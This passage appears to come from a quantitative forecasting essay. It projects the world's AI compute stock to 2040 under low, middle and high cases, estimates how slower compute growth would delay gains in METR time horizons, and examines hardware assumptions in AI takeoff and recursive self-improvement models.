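The calculation needs a starting stock. If additions have grown by a constant factor g for many years and no chips have retired, the stock is g ÷ (g − 1) times the latest year's additions. With Epoch AI's older estimate of 3.3× a year, it is 1.43 times the additions of 2026. Morgan Stanley expects spending to grow 61% in 2027 and 14% in 2028. If price-performance grows 1.4× a year, then, counting the additions of 2026 as 1:

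additions in 2027 = 1.61 × 1.4 ≈ 2.25, and the stock = 1.43 + 2.25 = 3.68

additions in 2028 = 2.25 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 3.60, and the stock = 3.68 + 3.60 = 7.28

The stock therefore grows 2.6× in 2027 and 2.0× in 2028. Additions rise only 1.6× in 2028, but the stock grows faster than that because the year's additions are still large compared with everything bought before.

Epoch AI's newer estimate, growth of 2.5× a year since 2024, implies an older and larger stock. With 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 33 million more added in 2026, the stock at the end of 2026 is 53 million, or 1.6 times that year's additions. The same spending then makes the stock grow 2.4× in 2027 and 1.9× in 2028.

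The next table continues this path to 2040. Spending starts at $1 trillion in 2026 and grows as Morgan Stanley expects until 2028, by 10% a year until 2030 and by 5% a year afterwards. It reaches $2.2 trillion in 2030, close to the analysts' consensus. Price-performance improves 1.4× a year until 2030, 1.35× a year until 2035 and 1.3× a year until 2040, and all chips stay in use.

| Year | Spending ($ trillion) | Additions (million H100-equivalents) | Stock at year's end (million) | Growth of the stock |
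|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.00 | 33 | 53 | 2.67× |
| 2027 | 1.61 | 75 | 128 | 2.41× |
| 2028 | 1.84 | 120 | 248 | 1.93× |
| 2029 | 2.02 | 185 | 433 | 1.74× |
| 2030 | 2.22 | 284 | 717 | 1.66× |
| 2031 | 2.33 | 403 | 1,121 | 1.56× |
| 2032 | 2.45 | 571 | 1,692 | 1.51× |
| 2033 | 2.57 | 810 | 2,502 | 1.48× |
| 2034 | 2.70 | 1,148 | 3,650 | 1.46× |
| 2035 | 2.83 | 1,628 | 5,278 | 1.45× |
| 2036 | 2.98 | 2,222 | 7,499 | 1.42× |
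| 2037 | 3.12 | 3,032 | 10,531 | 1.40× |
| 2038 | 3.28 | 4,139 | 14,671 | 1.39× |
| 2039 | 3.45 | 5,650 | 20,321 | 1.39× |
| 2040 | 3.62 | 7,712 | 28,033 | 1.38× |

Most of the slowdown comes by 2030. The stock grows more than 13-fold from 2026 to 2030, 7-fold from 2030 to 2035 and 5-fold from 2035 to 2040. From 2028 to 2040 it grows 113-fold, compared with 57-fold at Nesov's original rate of 1.4× a year and about 190-fold at the 1.55× a year he and romeo agreed on.

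### Low, middle and high cases

The path in the table can serve as the middle case. In the low case, spending rises 25% in 2027, as UBS expects, then falls 10% in 2028 and 25% in each of the next two years, before growing 5% a year. The three-year fall halves spending, much as American housing investment halved after 2006. Price-performance improves 1.3× a year until 2030 and 1.2× afterwards. Such slow improvement is plausible partly because the cost of manufacturing each unit of chip area has been rising, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026).

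In the high case, spending grows 80% in 2027, 40% in 2028, 25% in 2029 and 20% in 2030, then 10% a year, while price-performance improves 1.4× a year throughout. Spending reaches $3.8 trillion in 2030, about what the largest companies could afford without borrowing if their cash flow grew 50% a year. Demand might support this spending. A May 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* suggests that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the supply of chips to process them.

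| Case | Stock at end of 2028 (billion H100-equivalents) | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | Growth of the stock in 2040 | Spending in 2040 as a share of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 2.9 | 1.26× | 0.7% |
| Middle | 0.25 | 0.72 | 5.3 | 28 | 1.38× | 2.4% |
| High | 0.30 | 1.07 | 11.7 | 103 | 1.54× | 6.5% |

The last column starts from 1% in 2026 and assumes the world economy grows 3% a year after inflation. In the high case, AI spending would be about the same share of the world economy in 2040 as housing was of the American economy in 2005. None of the three cases allows for AI making the economy grow much faster. If it did, spending could rise far above the high case.

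Even in the low case, the stock of computing power grows 55-fold from 2026 to 2040. Spending halves between 2027 and 2030, but annual additions hardly fall because better chips offset most of the cut. If additions instead kept growing 2.5× a year, the stock in 2040 would be about 21 trillion H100-equivalents, more than 700 times the middle case. Extending the recent trend to 2040 would therefore produce a much larger error than choosing the wrong case.

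How much chips improve in the 2030s matters as much as spending. If price-performance stopped improving after 2035 in the middle case, the stock in 2040 would be about 15 billion H100-equivalents instead of 28 billion.

Power supply limits these cases more than chip production does. AI chips needed about 30 GW at the end of 2025. If computing per unit of energy improves 40% a year, they will need about 150 GW at the end of 2030 in the low case, 280 GW in the middle case and 380 GW in the high case. Judging from power supply and published forecasts, a range of 100–200 GW seemed reasonable, so the middle case is probably too high for 2030. With a limit of 200 GW, about 390 million H100-equivalents could run at the end of 2030, a little over a year later than the middle case, which reaches that level in autumn 2029. The effect of this delay would mostly disappear by 2040 if power supply then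 caught up, but if companies could never add power faster than in 2030, growth would stay lower too.

Chip production is a looser limit. In the high case, the chips added in 2030 would need about 110 GW, about half of the 226 GW that the world's lithography machines could supply that year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies another AI scenario, projects 373 GW of AI computing by 2031. This is physically possible by its own calculation, in which half of all lithography capacity could supply 390–430 GW between 2026 and 2031. But at $50 billion a gigawatt, it would cost nearly $19 trillion, or over $3 trillion a year for six years.

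*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, studies the shortage of skilled workers in chip manufacturing and finds a much higher limit: factories are unlikely to provide more than 10³⁶ FLOP in total by 2034. If every chip in the high case ran at full speed all the time, the total by then would be about 6 × 10³² FLOP, less than a thousandth of that limit.

### Mistakes that distort the path

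"Capacity" can mean either the stock of computing power or the additions to it, so the two are easy to confuse. In *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Emberson reports growth of 3.3× a year, but Epoch AI fitted that trend to the chips sold each quarter. Applying it to the stock of 20 million at the end of 2025 would give 218 million two years later, compared with 128 million in the middle case. Once growth in additions slows, the same mistake understates growth in the stock. Multiplying the 128 million at the end of 2027 by the 1.6× growth in additions would give 205 million for 2028 instead of 248 million.

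AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* has the same problem. It multiplies growth in chip efficiency (1.35× a year) by growth in chip production (1.65× a year) to estimate that the world's total stock of computing power grows about 2.25× a year. But multiplying those factors gives the growth in computing power produced each year. The stock grows at the same rate only after production has grown steadily for years, which it had not.

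Dividing all capital expenditure by the price of a chip greatly overstates the number of chips bought. Buyers paid about $196 billion for 13.3 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or $14,700 each. At that price, the $400 billion that hyperscalers spent that year would have bought 27 million, twice the real number. Much of the money went to buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers, and some of it paid for capacity that opens later. A forecaster can avoid most of this error by taking the starting level from chip sales and using capital expenditure only for the growth rate.

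A forecast based only on the largest companies' growth rate will slightly overstate growth for the world if other companies keep losing share. Five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their computing power therefore grew about 7% a year faster than the total.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, so a memory shortage now affects price-performance much more than it used to. Suppose a shortage lowers the improvement in price-performance in 2027 from 1.4× to 1.2×. In the middle case, all later additions would be 14% smaller but would grow at the same rate, so the stock in 2040 would also be about 14% smaller. A lasting change in the trend would have a much larger effect.

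General inflation causes a similar error, because estimates of price-performance usually exclude it while banks forecast spending in current dollars. At 3% inflation, this mismatch would overstate additions by half after fourteen years. The middle case uses Morgan Stanley's growth rates for 2027 and 2028 without removing inflation, so the middle case's later additions are about 6% too high. Its growth rates after 2028 are meant to exclude inflation.

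Retirements matter more when growth is slow. Retiring every chip after six years lowers the projected 2040 stock by 7% in the high case, 13% in the middle case and 25% in the low case. Retiring them after four years lowers the middle case by 27%. Owners could retire chips sooner if power stayed scarce, since a new chip does more work with the same electricity.

The largest error would be to apply the growth rate of training runs, 5× a year, to the stock of computing power. The stock would then reach 33 billion H100-equivalents in 2030, 46 times the middle case. Training runs also cannot keep outgrowing the stock for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. As a group, they could therefore gain little more than a factor of two by taking a larger share, though a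 single lab could gain more.

### Testing the 2025 forecasts on 2026

AI 2027 forecast growth from about 10 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Epoch AI's later figures suggest that the starting stock was only 6.7 million but tripled in a year, faster than the forecast's 2.25×. These two errors nearly cancelled out, since growing 10 million by 2.25× a year gives 51 million at the end of 2026, and the latest sales trend gives 53 million. If sales stay close to the middle case, the stock will pass 100 million during 2027.

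Nesov expected the largest site in 2026 to have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s and cost $22–28 billion. Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, which was the largest for a time, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and a capital cost of about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. That is about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, nearly the same as for systems built in 2024. A single site with Amazon's own chips is weak evidence about the average price of computing power, but it shows that a company can spend as much as a forecaster expects and still get less computing power.

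In the comments on his essay, Nesov thought that 2 GW sites were more likely than 5 GW sites in 2028. New Carlisle draws about 1.1 GW, but the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and at that rate the first 5 GW site will open around 2028. His main prediction is that growth will fall to about 1.4× once budgets stop rising. It concerns the years after 2027–2029, so events in 2026 could not refute it.

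Edelman and Ho predicted a slowdown "soon", but it has not yet appeared in the spending figures. The five largest American spenders doubled their capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026, and Epoch AI finds no statistically significant slowing in chip sales since 2024. OpenAI's July 2026 plan to spend at least $750 billion on compute through 2030 also looks closer to the old trend than to the delayed one, although it counts payments over several years, not the value of the chips in use. But the rule predicts only a small change this early. In the reconstruction above, OpenAI's growth in dollar terms would fall from 2.2× a year in 2025 to about 1.7× at the end of 2026 and 1.6× by mid-2028. It will take until at least 2028 to tell such a decline from ordinary variation.

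A 2024 forecast from Epoch AI has held up fairly well. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether power, chips, data or communication delays between chips would limit training runs. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that single sites could draw 1–5 GW by then. New Carlisle has already reached the lower end of that range. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the largest runs would have to grow about 3× a year to reach the study's figure by the end of 2030. That rate is at the top of the range Sevilla and Edelman expect. The study covered only technical feasibility, not whether anyone would be willing to pay for such a run.

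Annual additions of computing power will distinguish the three cases sooner than the total stock will. In 2028, additions grow about 1.2× in the low case, 1.6× in the middle case and 2× in the high case. The stock at the end of that year is only 1.8 times as large in the high case as in the low case, a gap about as wide as the uncertainty in many of Epoch AI's sales estimates. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* offers a separate check, since its survey of 86 sites covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

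## Converting slower compute growth into slower capability growth

In the middle case, the world's stock of computing power grows 2.4× in 2027 but only about 1.7× in 2030. AI progress need not slow by as much, because developers also improve their algorithms. But they find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need chips too. The effect of slower compute growth therefore depends largely on how much of this research would continue without the extra chips.

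*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a simple model in which halving the growth of compute halves the growth of capability. The paper measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR, which gives AI models software tasks and records how long skilled people take to complete them. An AI model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best AI models doubled about every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3× a year.

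### From compute to time horizon

The equations use these symbols:

- Y is the 50% time horizon, in minutes.
- C is training compute, in FLOP.
- E is experimental compute, the FLOP that a developer spends on testing ideas.
- A is the gain from better algorithms. If A doubles, the same training compute gives the result that twice as much gave before.
- t is time, in years.
- λ (lambda) measures how strongly extra experimental compute speeds up research.
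- β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

The first equation makes time horizon a function F of effective compute, which is A times C:

Y = F(A × C)

The second comes from an economic model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. More experiments raise this rate, while past progress lowers it by using up the easier ideas. If experimental compute grows steadily, the two effects come into balance:

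growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Growth here means the yearly change in the natural logarithm, so 3.5× a year counts as ln 3.5, or 1.25. Let γ (gamma) be the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Then:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the developer's research compute, C and E grow at the same rate as their total:

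growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of (C + E)

Both time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. That makes F a power law, with Y proportional to (A × C)^γ. As long as γ and the other constants stay the same, time-horizon growth remains proportional to compute growth.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and take 0.95 for λ ÷ β from an earlier study of OpenAI. With compute growing 3.5× a year, these values imply horizons that double every 7.5 months, close to the seven months observed:

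0.454 × 1.95 × 1.25 ≈ 1.11, and 12 × ln 2 ÷ 1.11 ≈ 7.5

The weakest assumption is that compute is the only input to research. This assumption rules out a software-only intelligence explosion from the start, and the historical trends cannot confirm it because compute, research staff and time horizons all grew exponentially over the same years. A model in which researchers accounted for most of the progress could also fit the trends.

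### A test on two families of models

If F is a power law, AI models that share the same algorithms should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute with both on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose members differ mainly in size. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also measured horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

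The researchers fitted a single slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of text to model size varied within the family. When the researchers replaced each model's compute with the minimum needed to reach the same prediction error, R² rose to 0.949.

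The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude, but it comes from only two model families, both much weaker than today's best models. It also tests only the first equation. Algorithms stay fixed within each family, so the data cannot show whether better algorithms depend on experimental compute.

Time horizons grew faster than the same slope would predict from training compute alone. If better algorithms account for the rest, they improved by about 3.5× a year, though the 95% interval is wide, from about 1.9× to 37×.

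### Why harder milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending up to 2030. They assumed that spending would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate and that computing power per dollar would improve as fast as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays near its old growth rate until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

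AI would complete one-week tasks with 50% success about two years later than on the old trend. One-month tasks would slip by four years, from 2029 to 2033, and one-month tasks at 80% success by seven years. The delay grows because every doubling still to come when growth slows takes longer than it would have:

delay = doublings left × (new doubling time − old doubling time)

Suppose compute growth falls from 3.5× to 1.7× a year, and the doubling time for AI time horizons (the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate) lengthens in proportion, from 7 months to 16.5. A milestone two doublings away is then delayed by 19 months, and one eight doublings away by more than six years. Requiring higher reliability also lengthens the delay, because a model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon and needs more doublings to reach a month.

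OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, so the dates in this forecast are probably too late by its own assumptions. But a larger total would prevent the slowdown only if it kept spending growing quickly after 2028. If the money is just spent earlier, milestones arrive sooner but growth still slows.

### Adding researchers and diminishing returns

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which research needs both compute and people. Labour gets a weight of 0.67 and experimental compute 0.33, and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6× a year. They estimate that halving compute growth would then cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. With compute growing 3.5× a year, their formula gives 42%:

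before: 1.31 × 1.25 + 0.64 × 0.47 ≈ 1.94

after: 1.31 × 0.63 + 0.64 × 0.47 ≈ 1.12

The difference is small because compute still drives training and part of research. If hiring slowed too, which seems likely when investment falls, the cut in time-horizon growth would move back towards 50%. AI that does research could change the result much more. If human and AI labour together grew 4× a year, halving compute growth would reduce time-horizon growth by only about a third.

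Diminishing returns, by contrast, lengthen the delays. The largest Llama and Qwen models gained slightly less from extra compute even after the adjustment for training data, so the researchers let γ fall as compute rises. This fits the data a little better, with an R² of 0.972, and delays one-week tasks by seven years instead of two, because each doubling now takes more compute than the last.

A shortage of text could produce such diminishing returns. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, feasible in 2026, could make good use of 400 trillion tokens of text. This assumes a sparse model, which uses only a small part of its network for each token and needs more text for the same compute. Developers had disclosed datasets of 36–40 trillion tokens, and could repeat each about five times with little loss. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 could use 1,400 trillion tokens.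 Developers can train on video, AI-written text or practice on tasks instead, so progress need not stop when text runs out. But nobody knows whether these substitutes will give the same return on compute.

### Why horizons sped up after 2024

METR's horizons have since grown much faster than the seven-month trend. By late 2026 they were doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the old relation to compute still held, compute would have had to grow 9× a year:

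3.5^(7/4) ≈ 9

No published estimate of compute growth is nearly that high, so something else must have changed. The leading candidate is the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that these models improved suddenly on three measures of capability and then kept improving two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. Around the same time, developers began to let models use more compute for each answer and to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Whitfill and colleagues leave out the compute that models use to answer, so a developer could lengthen time horizons by increasing it without raising C or E.

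The essay *METR Time Horizons* concludes that capability depends less on compute than people had thought, because capability grew faster in 2024–2025 while compute costs grew no faster than before.

Some of that progress may have been a one-off gain, because reinforcement learning started as a small part of training. Ryan Greenblatt guessed in *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (Redwood Research, May 2025) that developers could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning about 30-fold with the chips they already had. OpenAI had used ten times as much for its o3 model as for its predecessor, o1, and at that pace developers would reach a 30-fold increase in only one and a half generations. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as total compute.

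A one-off gain probably explains only part of the acceleration, unless developers have found others to replace it. If it explained all of the acceleration, horizons should have started to grow more slowly by now, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports continued fast progress.

The way METR measures horizons explains another part. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easy range in about 2023 and 2024, which made progress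 look faster than it was. This cannot explain the rapid growth beyond 30 minutes, but it means that F is not an exact power law.

Progress on real work has been slower. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of task AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. METR's update also found weaknesses in tasks that need judgment. When METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. The four-month doubling time therefore applies best to tasks whose results a computer can check, and forecasts of AI's effect on the economy should start from a slower rate.

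### How far research depends on compute

If better algorithms did not depend on compute at all, slower compute growth would do much less damage. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research estimates that training compute grows about 3.5× a year and that better algorithms add another 4.5×, so effective compute grows about 16×. Halving the growth of compute while algorithms kept improving at the same rate would reduce the growth of effective compute by only 23%:

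(½ × ln 3.5) ÷ (ln 3.5 + ln 4.5) ≈ 0.23

If algorithmic progress depended entirely on compute, the reduction would be 50%. Even the lower figure is a noticeable slowdown, so compute matters to the forecast whichever view is right. But AI could offset the slowdown by speeding up research.

The best evidence of such an effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's AI models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered this figure very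 uncertain.

This seems to contradict the proportional model, since capability growth nearly doubled without faster growth in training compute. But the finding covers C, while research depends on E. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. He assumes that research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and compute stays the same, research speeds up by less than half:

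2^0.55 ≈ 1.46

It doubles only if compute for experiments doubles too. When Tadepalli counts this extra compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. His argument rests on what Anthropic had reason to do, and outsiders cannot easily check what it did. Before the assessment appeared, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the acceleration shows up clearly only when the trend includes unreleased models. Without them, most of it could be a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in spring 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, suggested that this jump might come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not keep repeating. *Over eight months of progress in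 two* also lists more training compute as a likely factor, but quotes Anthropic's explanation that its researchers had made an important advance without much help from AI. METR's finding makes Todd's explanation unlikely for the whole year's acceleration, though it may still explain the Mythos jump.

The Anthropic evidence is a good reason to doubt that compute is the only input to research. It does not show that the acceleration would continue in a chip shortage, because Anthropic has not had to do research with a fixed supply of chips. METR also warned, according to Infobae, that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier comparison years.

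### Updating the forecast

Suppose time horizons double every four months while a developer's compute grows 3.5× a year. If compute growth then falls to 1.7× a year, the proportional model gives a new doubling time of 9.4 months:

4 × ln 3.5 ÷ ln 1.7 ≈ 9.4

If algorithms instead kept improving 4.5× a year regardless of compute, horizons would double every 5.4 months:

4 × (ln 3.5 + ln 4.5) ÷ (ln 1.7 + ln 4.5) ≈ 5.4

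Both are slower than today's rate, but the lower figure is still faster than the seven-month doubling trend of 2019–2025. Even if compute growth slowed greatly, AI could therefore keep improving as fast as it did in the early 2020s, at least on METR's tasks.

The slowdown would also take time to appear. A reply to *Slowdown After 2028* argues that progress lags compute because developers need time to learn how to use much larger training runs, and because research on a given supply of chips runs into diminishing returns only gradually. If compute growth slows greatly by 2029, the writer expects progress to be obviously slower only by 2031 or 2032. He guesses, with low confidence, that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped at once, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. The writer is almost certainly Greenblatt, whose Redwood Research post gives the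 same lag and refers to an earlier discussion of his own.

Whitfill and colleagues leave out this lag because, in their equations, the rate of algorithmic progress adjusts within months while compute is growing fast. It adjusts more slowly once compute growth has fallen. For example, if λ is 1 and growth in experimental compute drops from 3.5× to 1.7× a year, the rate of algorithmic progress completes half of its eventual decline in eight months, but takes 2.5 years to fall to half its original value, or longer if λ is smaller.

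The next table applies the proportional model to the middle case for the world's compute stock. It assumes that horizons are doubling every four months at the end of 2026 and that leading developers' compute has been growing 3.5× a year. In the last column, horizons respond to compute growth with a two-year lag.

| Increase in time horizon after 2026 | Four-month trend continues | Proportional model, no lag | Proportional model, two-year lag |
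|---|---|---|---|
| 8× | End of 2027 | Summer 2028 | End of 2027 |
| 64× | End of 2028 | Autumn 2030 | End of 2028 |
| 512× | End of 2029 | Autumn 2033 | Summer 2030 |
| 4,096× | End of 2030 | Early 2037 | Autumn 2032 |

The lag matters most for distant milestones. With it, horizons keep growing at the old rate through 2028, so a 4,096-fold increase arrives more than four years earlier. Developers' compute could also keep growing faster than the world's stock for a few years if they took a larger share of it, which would make the dates earlier still.

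The starting rate matters just as much. With no lag, horizons grow about 75-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. If the acceleration since 2024 proves temporary and the older relation between compute and horizons returns, they grow only about 12-fold.

With a two-year lag, the proportional model matches the unbroken trend until the end of 2028. Fast progress in 2027 and 2028 would therefore be weak evidence that AI no longer depends on compute, even if chip purchases had already slowed.

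## Replacing steady hardware growth in takeoff models

The proportional model of Whitfill and colleagues holds only until AI can speed up research without more chips. Takeoff models cover what happens then, estimating when AI will be able to do AI research by itself and how long it will then take to far exceed humans. Most of them already include some kind of limit or slowdown in hardware growth, so a forecaster who adds a few years for scarce chips may count the same slowdown twice. A model in which hardware kept growing at its recent rate would probably give dates that are too early.

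### The hardware in each model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when a developer could afford it. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model kept this method and added AI that automates research as it improves. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also models the wider economy. The AI 2027 team published a compute forecast with its scenario and has since built the AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The table adds a plain extrapolation by Genewein and colleagues for comparison.

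| Model | Growth of compute | Effect of AI on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Spending on the largest training run rises to a cap of about 1% of American GDP | None |
| Davidson | Depends on investment and on progress in chip research | AI automates part of chip research |
| GATE | Investors choose the amount that pays best | A larger economy pays for more chips |
| AI 2027 | World stock grows 2.25× a year to the end of 2027, then growth in chip production falls from 1.65× to about 1.25× | Slightly better chips by 2027 |
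| AI Futures Model | Leading developer's experimental compute grows about 3× a year now, 2× by 2030 | None |
| Genewein and colleagues | Spending grows 2.5× and price-performance 1.5× a year for a decade | None |

Only the last row assumes steady growth throughout. Genewein and colleagues multiply the two hardware rates by 3× a year for better algorithms and round the result down to 10× a year for effective compute. They also estimate that if spending stopped growing, the cost of running a fixed AI workload would still fall at least fourfold a year, or a millionfold in ten years. This assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast without the extra hardware, which is doubtful if research depends on experiments.

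AI 2027 expects wafers to become scarce after 2027. With chip efficiency still improving 1.35× a year, the computing power produced each year would then grow about 1.7× a year. The later scenario Europe 2031 attributes to AI 2027 a forecast of 435 GW of AI computing by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with that slowdown. With the slower growth, the stock of computing power in 2030 would need only about 360 GW at the 550 watts per H100-equivalent that AI 2027 gives for 2027.

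AI 2027's separate takeoff model assumed no growth in compute once AI could do the work of a company's best programmers. Slower hardware growth would therefore delay the start of that takeoff but could not make the takeoff itself any slower.

The AI Futures Model includes compute growth during takeoff. The slowdown in compute growth from 3× to 2× a year is a forecast that one of the model's creators made in an online discussion, and it applies only if nobody has built AGI (AI that can do almost everything people can) by then. The same person expects growth in research staff to slow from 2× to 1.5× a year. The 2× compute figure fits the middle case for the world's compute stock, which grows about 1.7× in 2030, if the leading AI developer's share rises by a fifth that year.

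The median date for superhuman programming moved five years, from AI 2027's forecast of January 2027 to December 2031. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about one of those years, and counting experimental compute as an input to research accounts for another.

The older models underestimated the pace of progress. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson's model put AGI in 2040 under the settings he chose, but compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected. With newer data, his model puts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

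### Putting in a slower path

The dates below assume that AI can automate research once the world's stock of computing power reaches a fixed multiple of its level at the end of 2026. They use the low, middle and high cases for that stock. They are only illustrations, because nobody knows the right multiple and better algorithms would lower it.

| Path | Stock reaches 10× | Growth over the next 3 years | Stock reaches 100× | Growth over the next 3 years |
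|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions keep growing 2.5× a year | Mid-2029 | 16× | End of 2031 | 16× |
| High | Late 2029 | 5.2× | Spring 2034 | 3.8× |
| Middle | Spring 2030 | 3.7× | Start of 2036 | 2.8× |
| Low | Summer 2033 | 2.0× | After 2040 | – |

If a tenfold increase in computing power is enough to start takeoff, the middle case delays the start by less than a year compared with the current trend. But the stock of computing power then grows only 3.7× over the next three years instead of 16×, so the slowdown affects the takeoff itself much more than its starting date. If AI research needs a hundredfold increase, the start is also delayed by four years.

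The AI Futures Model's developer tested a harsher change, in which the leading company's compute stops growing. If compute keeps growing, AI in the model automates all of the company's coding in 2030 and reaches superintelligence 16 months later, using the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the model. If growth stops at the start of 2027, AI automates coding in 2039 and the takeoff lasts well over five years. If growth stops at the start of 2029, AI automates coding in March 2031 and the takeoff lasts four years.

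Two more years of growth thus bring automation forward by eight years. By 2029 the model is already close to the threshold, and algorithmic progress takes years to slow after compute stops growing. The takeoff still takes three times as long as usual, because the company's supply of chips is fixed throughout.

Front-loading has a milder version of the same effect: it brings the takeoff forward but leaves less hardware growth to speed it up. In the middle case, the world's stock grows 141-fold from 2026 to 2036. A steady path to the same total would grow 1.64× a year and reach the tenfold mark in August 2031, over a year later than the middle case. In the three years after that mark, the stock would grow 4.4× on the steady path, compared with 3.7× in the middle case.

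A later takeoff would start with more chips. In the middle case, a takeoff that began in 2036 would have ten times the computing power of one that began in spring 2030. Kokotajlo therefore suspects that a takeoff after a long wait would be extremely fast. He also expects the first methods that can automate research to use computing power inefficiently, and inefficient methods are easier to improve.

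In the model, early takeoffs tend to be fast, which seems to contradict Kokotajlo's claim. This is because the same favourable settings make AI research assistants useful both before and after they take over all the coding. Both can be right, because Kokotajlo compares the same technology at two dates, while the model's early and late takeoffs differ in how well AI does research.

### How strong the feedback has to be

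Without growing hardware, a fast takeoff needs AI to improve its own algorithms at an increasing rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when this "self-sustaining acceleration" happens, with progress speeding up even though research staff, compute and other outside inputs stay the same.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The strength of the feedback is a product of three numbers:

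feedback = return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from algorithms

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have been about 3× a year, so the return is about 1. The last number is about 6.5, which means that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 15 points to the index (6.5 × ln 10). Progress accelerates if the product is greater than 1, so each index point must raise research effort by about 15%:

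1 × 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold gain in productivity from a recent model, Claude Mythos Preview. If those 16 points brought the whole gain, each was worth about 9%:

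ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087, and 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

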